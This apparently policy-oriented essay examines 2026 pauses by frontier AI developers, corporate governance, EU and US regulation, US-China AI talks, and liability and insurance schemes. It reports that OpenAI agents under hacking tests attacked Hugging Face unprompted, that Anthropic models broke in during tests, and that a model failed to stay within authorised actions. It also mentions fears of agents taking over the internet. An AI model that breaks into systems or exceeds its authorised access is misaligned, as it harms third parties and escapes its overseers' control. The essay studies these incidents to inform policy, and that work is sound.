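In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents was being tested for hacking ability when, without being told to, the agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over the following months, the two leading developers slowed down several times.

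| Decision | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training of its latest models, August | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks |
| Anthropic pauses riskier kinds of training and external hacking tests, August | Break-ins by its own models during tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models, September | More security breaches by its agents | Unclear whether it has ended |
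| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Failures in internal tests | Cancelled a release planned for October |
| Anthropic delays training its next model, announced in November | No incident, according to the company | At least six weeks |

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources to safety during its August pause. In September, Altman told staff he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Employees of AI companies also pressed for restraint in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

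On September 12 Dario Amodei linked to that letter in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that calls to slow down had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He thought another year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

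Amodei proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with China. He committed Anthropic only to giving evaluators this access, the one step a company can take alone. He wrote that some kinds of agreement between companies would be legally difficult and would need government support.

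Altman agreed and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he didn't expect research to slow, and thought companies could withhold what they developed instead. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. None of them accepted a binding limit on his company's speed.

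### Did slowing down cost much?

In its November 30 essay *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI said its September pause had come at a real competitive cost, but it hasn't published figures. OpenAI was also short of chips in September, and Siddiqui reports that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because of demand for its newest model. Chips that aren't training a model can serve customers, so a pause may cost less when demand is that high.

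OpenAI gave up a product launch when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Customers don't want an agent like that either, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back. A model that worked perfectly for customers but made a catastrophe slightly more likely would test OpenAI's restraint more.

Anthropic may have faced something closer to that test. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its model Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. If he is right, Anthropic kept a finished product off the market while its rivals gained ground, which counts against the claim that companies always race. But the size of the lead is his own estimate.

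The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November is harder to judge. It affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety and security, but smaller-scale research continued and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic also released two new models on November 9, ten days before its initial public offering, which raised $81.3 billion.

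Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but Tech Trenches is wrong to conclude from this that investors didn't see the delay as a cost. The post explains that Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a model by more than a month, so its share price probably reflected the delay before Amodei's essay appeared. A stock index was also adding the company that day, which forces some funds to buy its shares.

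### How voluntary were the pauses?

No law forced either company to stop, but most of the pauses followed embarrassing failures. A company whose agents have broken into other people's computers may face lawsuits, investigations and frightened customers, and it may not know whether its models will do it again. These pressures can make pausing the profitable choice. The pauses after incidents therefore show that companies respond to accidents, but not that they'll hold back a dangerous model before one happens.

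The November delay is a better example of acting early. Amodei said no incident or suspected incident prompted it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The extra time had helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, a large number to discover only after slowing down.

### Can anyone check?

Tech Trenches, a blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for the training or will see when it begins, though even the blog's author believes that Anthropic moved something. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough to continue. The best evidence that the delay is real is that Anthropic disclosed it in the documents for its share sale, where a company that misleads investors can face heavy penalties.

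OpenAI's September pause is just as hard to follow from outside. Webtekno reported in Turkish on December 1 that it was unclear whether the pause was still in force (*OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*).

In its November essay, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people and said companies could raise them as safety methods improved. It suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay doesn't explain where to set the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. OpenAI calculates its perplexity figures from its own private code, so outsiders can't reproduce them.

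Embedded evaluators could solve much of this problem. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, began assessing Anthropic after an agreement in October. In November it reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would without help from AI. A company might prefer to keep such useful information from its rivals, so the report suggests that the evaluators see more than outsiders do. They can report that a company has broken a promise, but they can't enforce it.

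### A wait of 14 days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called for a law to slow the process by which AI improves AI. He wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Until there is such a law, Anthropic will wait 14 days.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds Anthropic's offer so small that it nearly leaves him speechless. He imagines that once AI can improve itself, six more generations of models might be enough to reach a critical level. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days.

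The real delay would be shorter still, because Anthropic can keep using its previous model while it waits. If each new model made research 20% faster than the last, waiting 14 days would lose about three days of work at the old pace, or 17 days over six generations. Waiting 60 to 90 days would lose 12 to 18 days per model. The rule would matter much more if a single new model made research several times faster, which is the situation Amodei wants to prevent.

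Anthropic lets its safety researchers use a new model immediately, so the wait also gives them a two-week head start, an advantage these figures don't include. But the company itself decides which research counts as safety, and work that makes a model easier to control can also make it more capable.

Amodei recommends that the law require at least 60 days, but Anthropic is offering 14. He describes this as a small first step and says that Anthropic may lengthen it. A collective-action problem would also lead us to expect a gap between what he wants the law to require and what he will do alone, just as the hockey players who voted for a helmet rule in a secret ballot didn't start wearing helmets on their own first.

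### Racing to the top

Amodei argues that one careful company can improve the others without a law, through what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. The safety policies that spread after 2023 and OpenAI's quick promise to match Anthropic on evaluators are some evidence of such a race.

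This works best for practices that applicants and customers can see and that companies can afford. It hasn't yet led another company to match a long delay. Loopholes can also spread. In 2025, OpenAI made some of its safeguards depend on what its rivals do, and Anthropic did something similar in 2026, though that doesn't show that one copied the other.

Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much Anthropic has sped up AI progress, which nobody has measured.

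### Is competition to blame?

It is hard to tell how much competition affected these decisions, because nobody can observe what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would have done without the others. A monopolist might also have cut short its tests, since it would want revenue sooner and would bear only part of any harm. Competition may even have caused some of the pauses, because customers who distrust one company's agents can switch to another's. OpenAI's hurry to launch before Google's conference is some evidence that competition sped it up, but a company might choose that date just for publicity.

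We therefore have to rely partly on people's judgment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI in late 2025. The experts used the Delphi method, in which people give estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their estimates. One of the risks was competition, in which companies or states rush to gain an advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems.

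The experts gave competition an average severity of 3.49 out of 5 over the next five years, the same as AI's own dangerous abilities and among the five highest scores. They estimated a 16.6% chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe if companies and governments took no additional measures, and a chance of between 5% and 10% with practical measures in place.

This survey counts an event as a catastrophe if, for example, it causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The financial threshold is lower than the damage from Fukushima, so the 16.6% isn't an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. The risks overlap. If a company rushed out a model that helped someone build a weapon, an expert could blame competition, the model's abilities or the person who misused it. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise beliefs rather than measured frequencies.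 The experts gave them before the pauses of 2026, which might have raised or lowered some of their estimates.

### Can a company with a social purpose do better?

In *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, a 2023 working paper, Joshua Gans concludes that a developer that cares more about safety than profit couldn't prevent the harm from unrestricted AGI sold by ordinary companies. He reaches this conclusion even after assuming, in the developer's favour, that the dangers of AGI are real, a safe version is possible, and some funders will pay for it although another product would earn more.

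His argument begins once both versions are on the market and the socially minded developer has to win customers away from the unrestricted one. That is difficult. Suppose people would pay $100 a month for the unrestricted version and $80 for the safe one, which refuses some requests, and that each costs $10 a month to run. The company selling the unrestricted version can cut its price to $10 without losing money, which leaves its customers $90 better off. To match that, the socially minded developer would have to pay each customer $10 a month to use the safe version. It would lose $20 per customer each month, or $120 billion a year with 500 million customers.

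An ordinary company develops the unrestricted version because it can see that its rival couldn't afford to do this. If it expected the rival to do so, it might never develop that version.

In the working paper, Gans wrote that a socially minded developer would have neither the incentive nor the ability to win this contest. In the version published in *Management Science*, *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, he attributes the failure to a "prohibitive financial cost". That is more hopeful, because costs can change. If people would pay $95 for the safe version, the loss in the example falls to $30 billion a year. If they would pay more than $100, the safe version wins without a subsidy. Research that makes safe AI more useful could therefore let it win, even though a developer's good intentions can't.

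### OpenAI's experience

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity to develop AI for everyone's benefit. Its founders announced pledges of $1 billion, but it received only about $130 million in donations, far too little to train leading models. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take money from investors. Their profits were capped, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors. The charity's board stayed in control and had no obligations to the investors. The charity ran out of money while it was still doing research, much earlier than Gans's developer, which runs out while competing for customers.

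The board used its power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. Many of the employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but little of the company would have remained if the staff had left. Employees can press a company to be careful, as they did in the open letter, but they can also defeat a board that tries to restrain it.

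OpenAI removed the cap on profits in October 2025 and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' profits. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% and appoints the board. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions, including that directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding on safety and security. OpenAI has made its 2026 pauses under this arrangement, but it also had strong commercial reasons to pause, so it's hard to tell whether the rule made any difference.

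Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in Anthropic, can choose most of the company's directors. Under company policy, the board approves changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the trust. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause despite this structure, perhaps because the trustees accepted the argument that the world would be less safe if Anthropic alone paused.

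Since November, anyone has been able to buy Anthropic's shares, and investors who paid for growth may be less patient with delays. The directors may put the public first, but outsiders can't easily make them do so. Delaware law governs both Anthropic and OpenAI. It allows only shareholders with large enough holdings to sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose, which excludes the people who would bear most of the harm from a disaster.

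## Have governments kept up with AI?

The people who would bear most of the harm from an AI disaster have no say in how the companies are run, so they depend on governments, which can set binding rules for every company in their territory. *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*, a September 2026 New York Times report by Satariano and Kang, describes governments around the world struggling to respond. Darren Jones, a British member of parliament who worked on technology policy under the previous prime minister, told the reporters that "we're not set up to keep up with the pace of development".

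After more than 20 interviews, the reporters call the gap between AI and policy one of the widest ever. The dates of laws and the results of tests give a rough idea of how wide it is, but interviews can't.

### Measuring the gap

METR, the non-profit that began assessing Anthropic in October, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can finish. It gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each one. It then fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to task length. A model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The table compares METR's estimates, mostly from *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), with the progress of the European Union's AI Act.

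| Date | Step in the AI Act | Time horizon of a leading model |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law | Seconds (GPT-3) |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the text | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for general-purpose models | 3.6 hours (GPT-5) |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |
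| December 2027 | Rules begin for many high-risk uses | Unknown |

The EU took more than five years to get from proposing its AI Act to having enforceable rules for models such as GPT-5. The rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, are taking even longer. They were due in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

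The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated in 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every four months. At that pace, they would double nine times, a 512-fold increase, if a law took three years from proposal to taking effect. The best models could go from one-minute tasks to tasks of eight and a half hours in that time. Measured growth has been similar. METR tested Mythos Preview three years after GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and found that its time horizon was at least 274 times as long as GPT-4's.

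The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's January table lists a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. Over three years, the slower pace implies growth by a factor of about 48 and the faster one by a factor of about 5,000. METR has since cut some recent estimates by up to 20%, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

A model that can finish tasks 512 times as long isn't 512 times as dangerous. METR's tasks have clear goals, which much real work lacks, and a model that fails half the time may be of little use to a criminal. The harm a model does also depends on who can use it and whether defenders have something equally good. But danger can also rise suddenly. If every earlier model failed at the last step of a cyberattack, a slightly better one might complete the whole attack.

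Laws don't become outdated as fast as AI improves. A duty to report serious accidents suits a model with a 16-hour horizon as well as one with a four-minute horizon. Laws become outdated faster when they depend on details that change. The AI Act, for example, generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, which seemed reasonable when a model under test could do little outside the laboratory. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Satariano and Kang report that enforcement is therefore unclear.

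In this case, a rule seems to have come too late. Researchers had warned for years that AI might escape from a test, and a law could have required companies to isolate agents while testing their hacking skills.

### What the new rules change

Since August, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, appoint outside experts to evaluate the models and order fixes. It can ultimately block a model across Europe. It can also fine these developers up to 3% of annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $50 billion in revenue could owe $1.5 billion. The 7% maximum that Satariano and Kang mention applies to banned uses of AI.

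Regulators can fine a company before anyone is harmed, so fines can deter a company that could never pay for a catastrophe. But they work only if the regulator is likely to notice a violation. Suppose the company could save $500 million by skipping a legally required precaution. Skipping it would save money on average if the chance of paying the maximum fine were less than one in three. The Commission's AI safety unit has only about 40 people, and the 60-member scientific panel that advises it has existed only since June 2026.

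California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. They also can't punish employees who warn the authorities about such risks. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027, and Illinois also has a law. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for a leading company. Its law matters more for making a company's published safety plan legally binding. A company can still weaken its plan, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause, but it must publish its reasons within 30 days.

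The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers the whole country but has no legal force. President Trump, who called it "morally binding", signed it on September 29 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it calls for internal safety controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

The Accord could still have some effect, because directors who ignore an auditor's written warning would find it hard to claim later that they didn't know. But if the companies choose and pay their own auditors, as they do in accounting, the auditors will have a reason to be lenient. In Gan's model, the Accord also doesn't change the incentive to race.

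The day after the signing, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC enforces an old ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, so the investigation gives companies a reason not to exaggerate how safe their products are. The agency would have a harder case against a company that took enormous risks but was honest about them.

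### Did the American and Chinese talks continue?

Officials from the United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that month, the White House said the next meeting would take place by November (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the two sides to share testing methods and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

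The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next meeting would be on November 27, but there seems to be no public confirmation that it took place. In December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays reporting by the South China Morning Post, said the status of both the dialogue and the warning channel was unclear. It added that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have met about AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November.

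After Trump and Xi met, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither side has explained how anyone would check compliance. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

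A warning channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. It wouldn't reassure either country that its rival was holding back, which they would need to know in a stag hunt. Shared testing methods might help more, because two governments that ran the same tests would have less reason to disagree about the danger. But Gong Ke, a Chinese AI expert quoted in The Free Press Journal, says the countries still need to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents to report.

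A dispute over tariffs or chips could also end the talks on AI accidents, and the current trade truce lasts only until January 10, 2027 (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

### Fear of falling behind

Many governments worry that strict rules would hand the industry to another country. Satariano and Kang report that senior EU officials asked whether regulation would hurt the EU economically and geopolitically if others didn't follow. President Macron of France warned in 2025 that if the Americans and Chinese had all the leading companies, Europe might have the best regulations in the world but "we won't be regulating anything".

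Macron's argument is too strong. The AI Act applies to any company that sells a model in Europe, wherever it is based, so American and Chinese developers must comply or give up the European market. It is more reasonable to worry that these developers might release models later in Europe, or that European businesses might adopt AI more slowly than their competitors. A small country has less bargaining power, because a developer could leave its market without losing much.

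The United States has the most leverage over frontier developers, since most of them are American. But Trump told the United Nations in September that the country would reject "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. The day before he spoke, countries including Germany and Canada called for a global oversight body without American support, according to *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026). Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee in China, rejected calls to slow down and said that "development is paramount". The United States and China can each cite the other as a reason not to move first.

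### Lobbying and elections

Federal filings show that OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Meta spent $24.4 million lobbying on all issues, including AI. That was about 0.015% of its revenue, so even a small chance of avoiding an expensive law would justify the spending.

AI companies and their investors have put more money into elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It supports candidates who favour lighter, national rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. The industry is therefore divided, though much more of this money backed lighter rules.

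It's hard to say what the lobbying money achieved. In April 2026, Representative Lori Trahan was so alarmed by Anthropic's description of its model Mythos that she crossed the House floor to speak to a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte. They quickly drafted a bill to require safety testing, but five months later it still hadn't come to a vote. Satariano and Kang report that lobbying was intense, but also that some members wanted to wait until after the midterm elections and others didn't want to defy Trump.

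Voters then gave Democrats control of both chambers. In one exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That gives politicians a new reason to act on AI, but not necessarily on its catastrophic risks. The question combined AI with data centres, which people often oppose because of electricity prices or noise. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures restricting data centres.

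Trump can also veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

### Who may regulate?

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, and opponents of state rules have repeatedly tried to stop the states from filling the gap. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the FTC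 argued in a proposed policy statement in July 2026 that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's, which aimed to prevent discrimination by AI. By then Colorado, facing lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, had replaced its law with a weaker one.

The industry mainly argues that 50 sets of state rules would be expensive and contradictory. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and claims that a single national rule would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI.

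The group's chief executive, Matt Schruers, also worries about small businesses (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His concern is reasonable for rules that cover every website or app, but it has little to do with frontier models. The bill by Trahan and Obernolte, now called the FRONTIER Act, covers only developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, which few small businesses could afford.

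A draft of the bill would have overridden some state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI." If time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow 512-fold in that time. Trahan is now rewriting the bill to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Companies would then have to meet one minimum standard everywhere, and states could still respond to new dangers before Congress did. But companies might face stricter rules in some states, which the industry wants to avoid.

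### Learning from the companies

Trahan learned about the dangers of Mythos from Anthropic, the company that built it. Anthropic chose to publish its warning, but a company that kept quiet could have left her with nothing to act on. In September, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, described "an extraordinary transfer of power away from governments" to a few companies and individuals (Hendrix (2026), in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*). Knowledge is part of that power, as it was for Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima.

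Hiring experts would help, but frontier developers can pay them far more than a ministry can. The companies may not understand their own models well enough either. At the forum where Gao spoke, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they set for it.

Governments have nevertheless built some expertise quickly. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, and within about a year the two were jointly testing models before their release. In 2025, American government testers found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI, which cooperated voluntarily, fixed them within one business day, faster than any law could have worked. But the testers needed the company's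 consent, and a developer with something to hide has the most reason to refuse it.

### When governments moved quickly

Existing law can apply to a new technology immediately. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI restored the service there about a month later, after adding privacy notices and controls. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement was 1,500 times the largest fine for one violation of California's AI law. In both cases, someone could easily show what the company had done. Existing laws will be less useful against a danger that nobody can trace, or one that leaves nobody to sue.

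Governments can also make new rules quickly. China published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and put a revised version into force that August. The rules deal largely with what chatbots may say, and the government already had firm views on that subject and experienced censors. China still has no comprehensive AI law, although it said in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one.

In the United States, a spying scandal around Nvidia's chief executive broke on October 29, 2026. On November 16, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in foreign data centres. The department needed only 18 days because Congress had already given it power over exports. Trahan's bill would create new powers, so it needs a majority in both chambers and probably the president's signature.

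Even the EU can legislate quickly. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, and the change became law eight months later. The same law banned AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent from December 2, 2026, less than a year after users of xAI's chatbot Grok caused an international scandal by making such images. Legislators can act within a year when a visible harm angers voters and few companies want to defend it.

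### Would earlier rules have helped?

The best defence of slow governments is that faster ones would have regulated the wrong things. The AI Act as proposed in 2021 focused on uses such as facial recognition and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. If the EU had passed it within a year, it would have predated ChatGPT and needed major changes almost immediately. Valérie Hayer, a member of the European Parliament, told reporters that even when Parliament adopted the later version, "we couldn't even conceive of what AI is now able to do".

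California offers a more direct comparison because its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed one frontier AI bill in September 2024 and signed another exactly a year later. The first, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, to be able to shut their models down and, from 2026, to hire outside auditors. Newsom objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them. The law he signed in 2025 also singles out large models and addresses much the same dangers, but it relies mainly on disclosure and requires neither audits nor a way to shut models down. The extra year produced a law that was easier to pass, but it did not show that the first bill was wrong to target large models.

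If SB 1047 had become law, it would have been in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Unlike the AI Act, it imposed duties starting before training, so it would have covered models still being tested. But most of the catastrophes it defined involved mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, so OpenAI could have complied and still isolated its tests poorly.

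## Which changes to incentives could work for AI?

Bills like SB 1047 would require developers to take particular precautions. Governments could instead change what developers gain or lose, so that developers have their own reasons to be careful. Some proposals make developers pay for the risks they create. Others reduce the reward for being first, help rules keep up with the technology, or change who owns the companies.

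### Making developers pay

Someone who sues an AI company for negligence has to show that it failed to take a reasonable precaution. That is hard when only the company knows which precautions were available. Strict liability removes that burden and gives the company a reason to look for precautions that no court would think of. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that American courts could apply strict liability to frontier AI without a new statute. Courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting.

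Some of the best evidence that this kind of liability works comes from workplaces. American employers generally have to compensate injured workers whether or not anyone was careless, and a bad record raises many employers' insurance premiums. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that workplace deaths would have been more than 20% higher without this system. But workplace accidents are common enough for insurers to learn which employers are dangerous, and nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes.

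Victims also need a court with power over the developer. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients can sue the local company, but the law doesn't settle whether the American developer owes them anything. Tran considers pooled compensation funds, but sees large political barriers to an international agreement.

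A fund can also pay victims without deterring carelessness. Trout (2025) gives the example of the US oil spill fund in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Most of the fund's money comes from a fixed tax per barrel, so careful and careless oil companies pay the same rate.

### Charging for near misses

Strict liability doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem. Weil's solution is that when a smaller accident reveals the danger of a catastrophe, courts would charge for that danger by adding punitive damages to the victim's compensation.

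Suppose releasing a model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $100 million of damage, and a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe that does $2 trillion. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $200 million. If the company pays only after the smaller accident, the punitive damages must be 100 times the expected harm, or $20 billion, because that accident has only a 1% chance of happening.

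A company worth $10 billion couldn't pay that either. But if the smaller accident had a 10% chance of happening, punitive damages of $2 billion would be enough. Weil's method therefore works best for dangers that usually give some warning. The attack on Hugging Face may have been such a warning, since agents that can break into one company's computers might also break into more important ones.

American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the first example is 200 times the compensation. Judges and juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and experts disagree enormously about it.

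Liability after the event cannot deter a company from risking human extinction, however rich the company is. A possible lawsuit affects a company's decision only because the company expects to pay if it loses. If everyone is dead, nobody can sue, so the expected payment is zero. Executives would die too, but that gives them the same reason to be careful with or without the law. An insurer wouldn't charge for the risk of extinction either, because it would never have to pay the claim. Governments can deter such a risk only in advance, by charging for it, punishing near misses or forbidding the dangerous activity.

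### Compulsory insurance

Insurers have been wary of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from some business policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Tran reports that major insurers are also trying out policies for smaller losses, such as those from a chatbot's false statements. An exclusion leaves a company liable, but no insurer then has a reason to check the company's precautions.

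Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks a law requiring insurance could help if it is narrow. He warns against making many AI companies buy about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. He expects that insurers would then compete on price and mostly wait to see what claims came in, while the largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, which would have little reason to restrain them.

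Trout would instead require only the few leading developers to buy insurance, with at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. They couldn't buy it from their own subsidiaries. His conversations with insurers suggest that some would offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for a premium of 6% to 10% of that amount, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for a typical policy against cyberattacks. He expects few to offer much more than $500 million.

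The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they refused, it could force insurers to cover them jointly at a higher price. Members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so they have a reason to share safety research and pressure careless members. But AI developers compete directly, so they may share less than nuclear companies do.

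Trout finds that insurers have priced some unfamiliar dangers well. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 caused $3 billion in insured losses, yet cyber insurers paid out only about 32% of their premiums that year. But insurers didn't foresee the September 11 attacks or the long lockdowns of the COVID-19 pandemic. Trout concludes that insurers can handle a danger they recognise, even if they are unsure of its size, but fail badly when they haven't thought of it.

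A $2 billion policy is also small compared with the worst disasters. In the earlier example, a company could halve a 1% risk of a $2 trillion disaster by spending $1 billion. That precaution would save its insurer only an expected $10 million, so the insurer wouldn't insist on it. Insurance could still make developers take cheaper precautions that they had overlooked, and some of these might prevent larger disasters too.

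Expensive insurance could protect big companies from new competitors. At an annual premium of 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, which the largest developers could afford but most start-ups couldn't. Trout's proposal exempts companies that aren't at the frontier, and he suggests that smaller developers could buy less cover if the law did include them.

### A limit on risk

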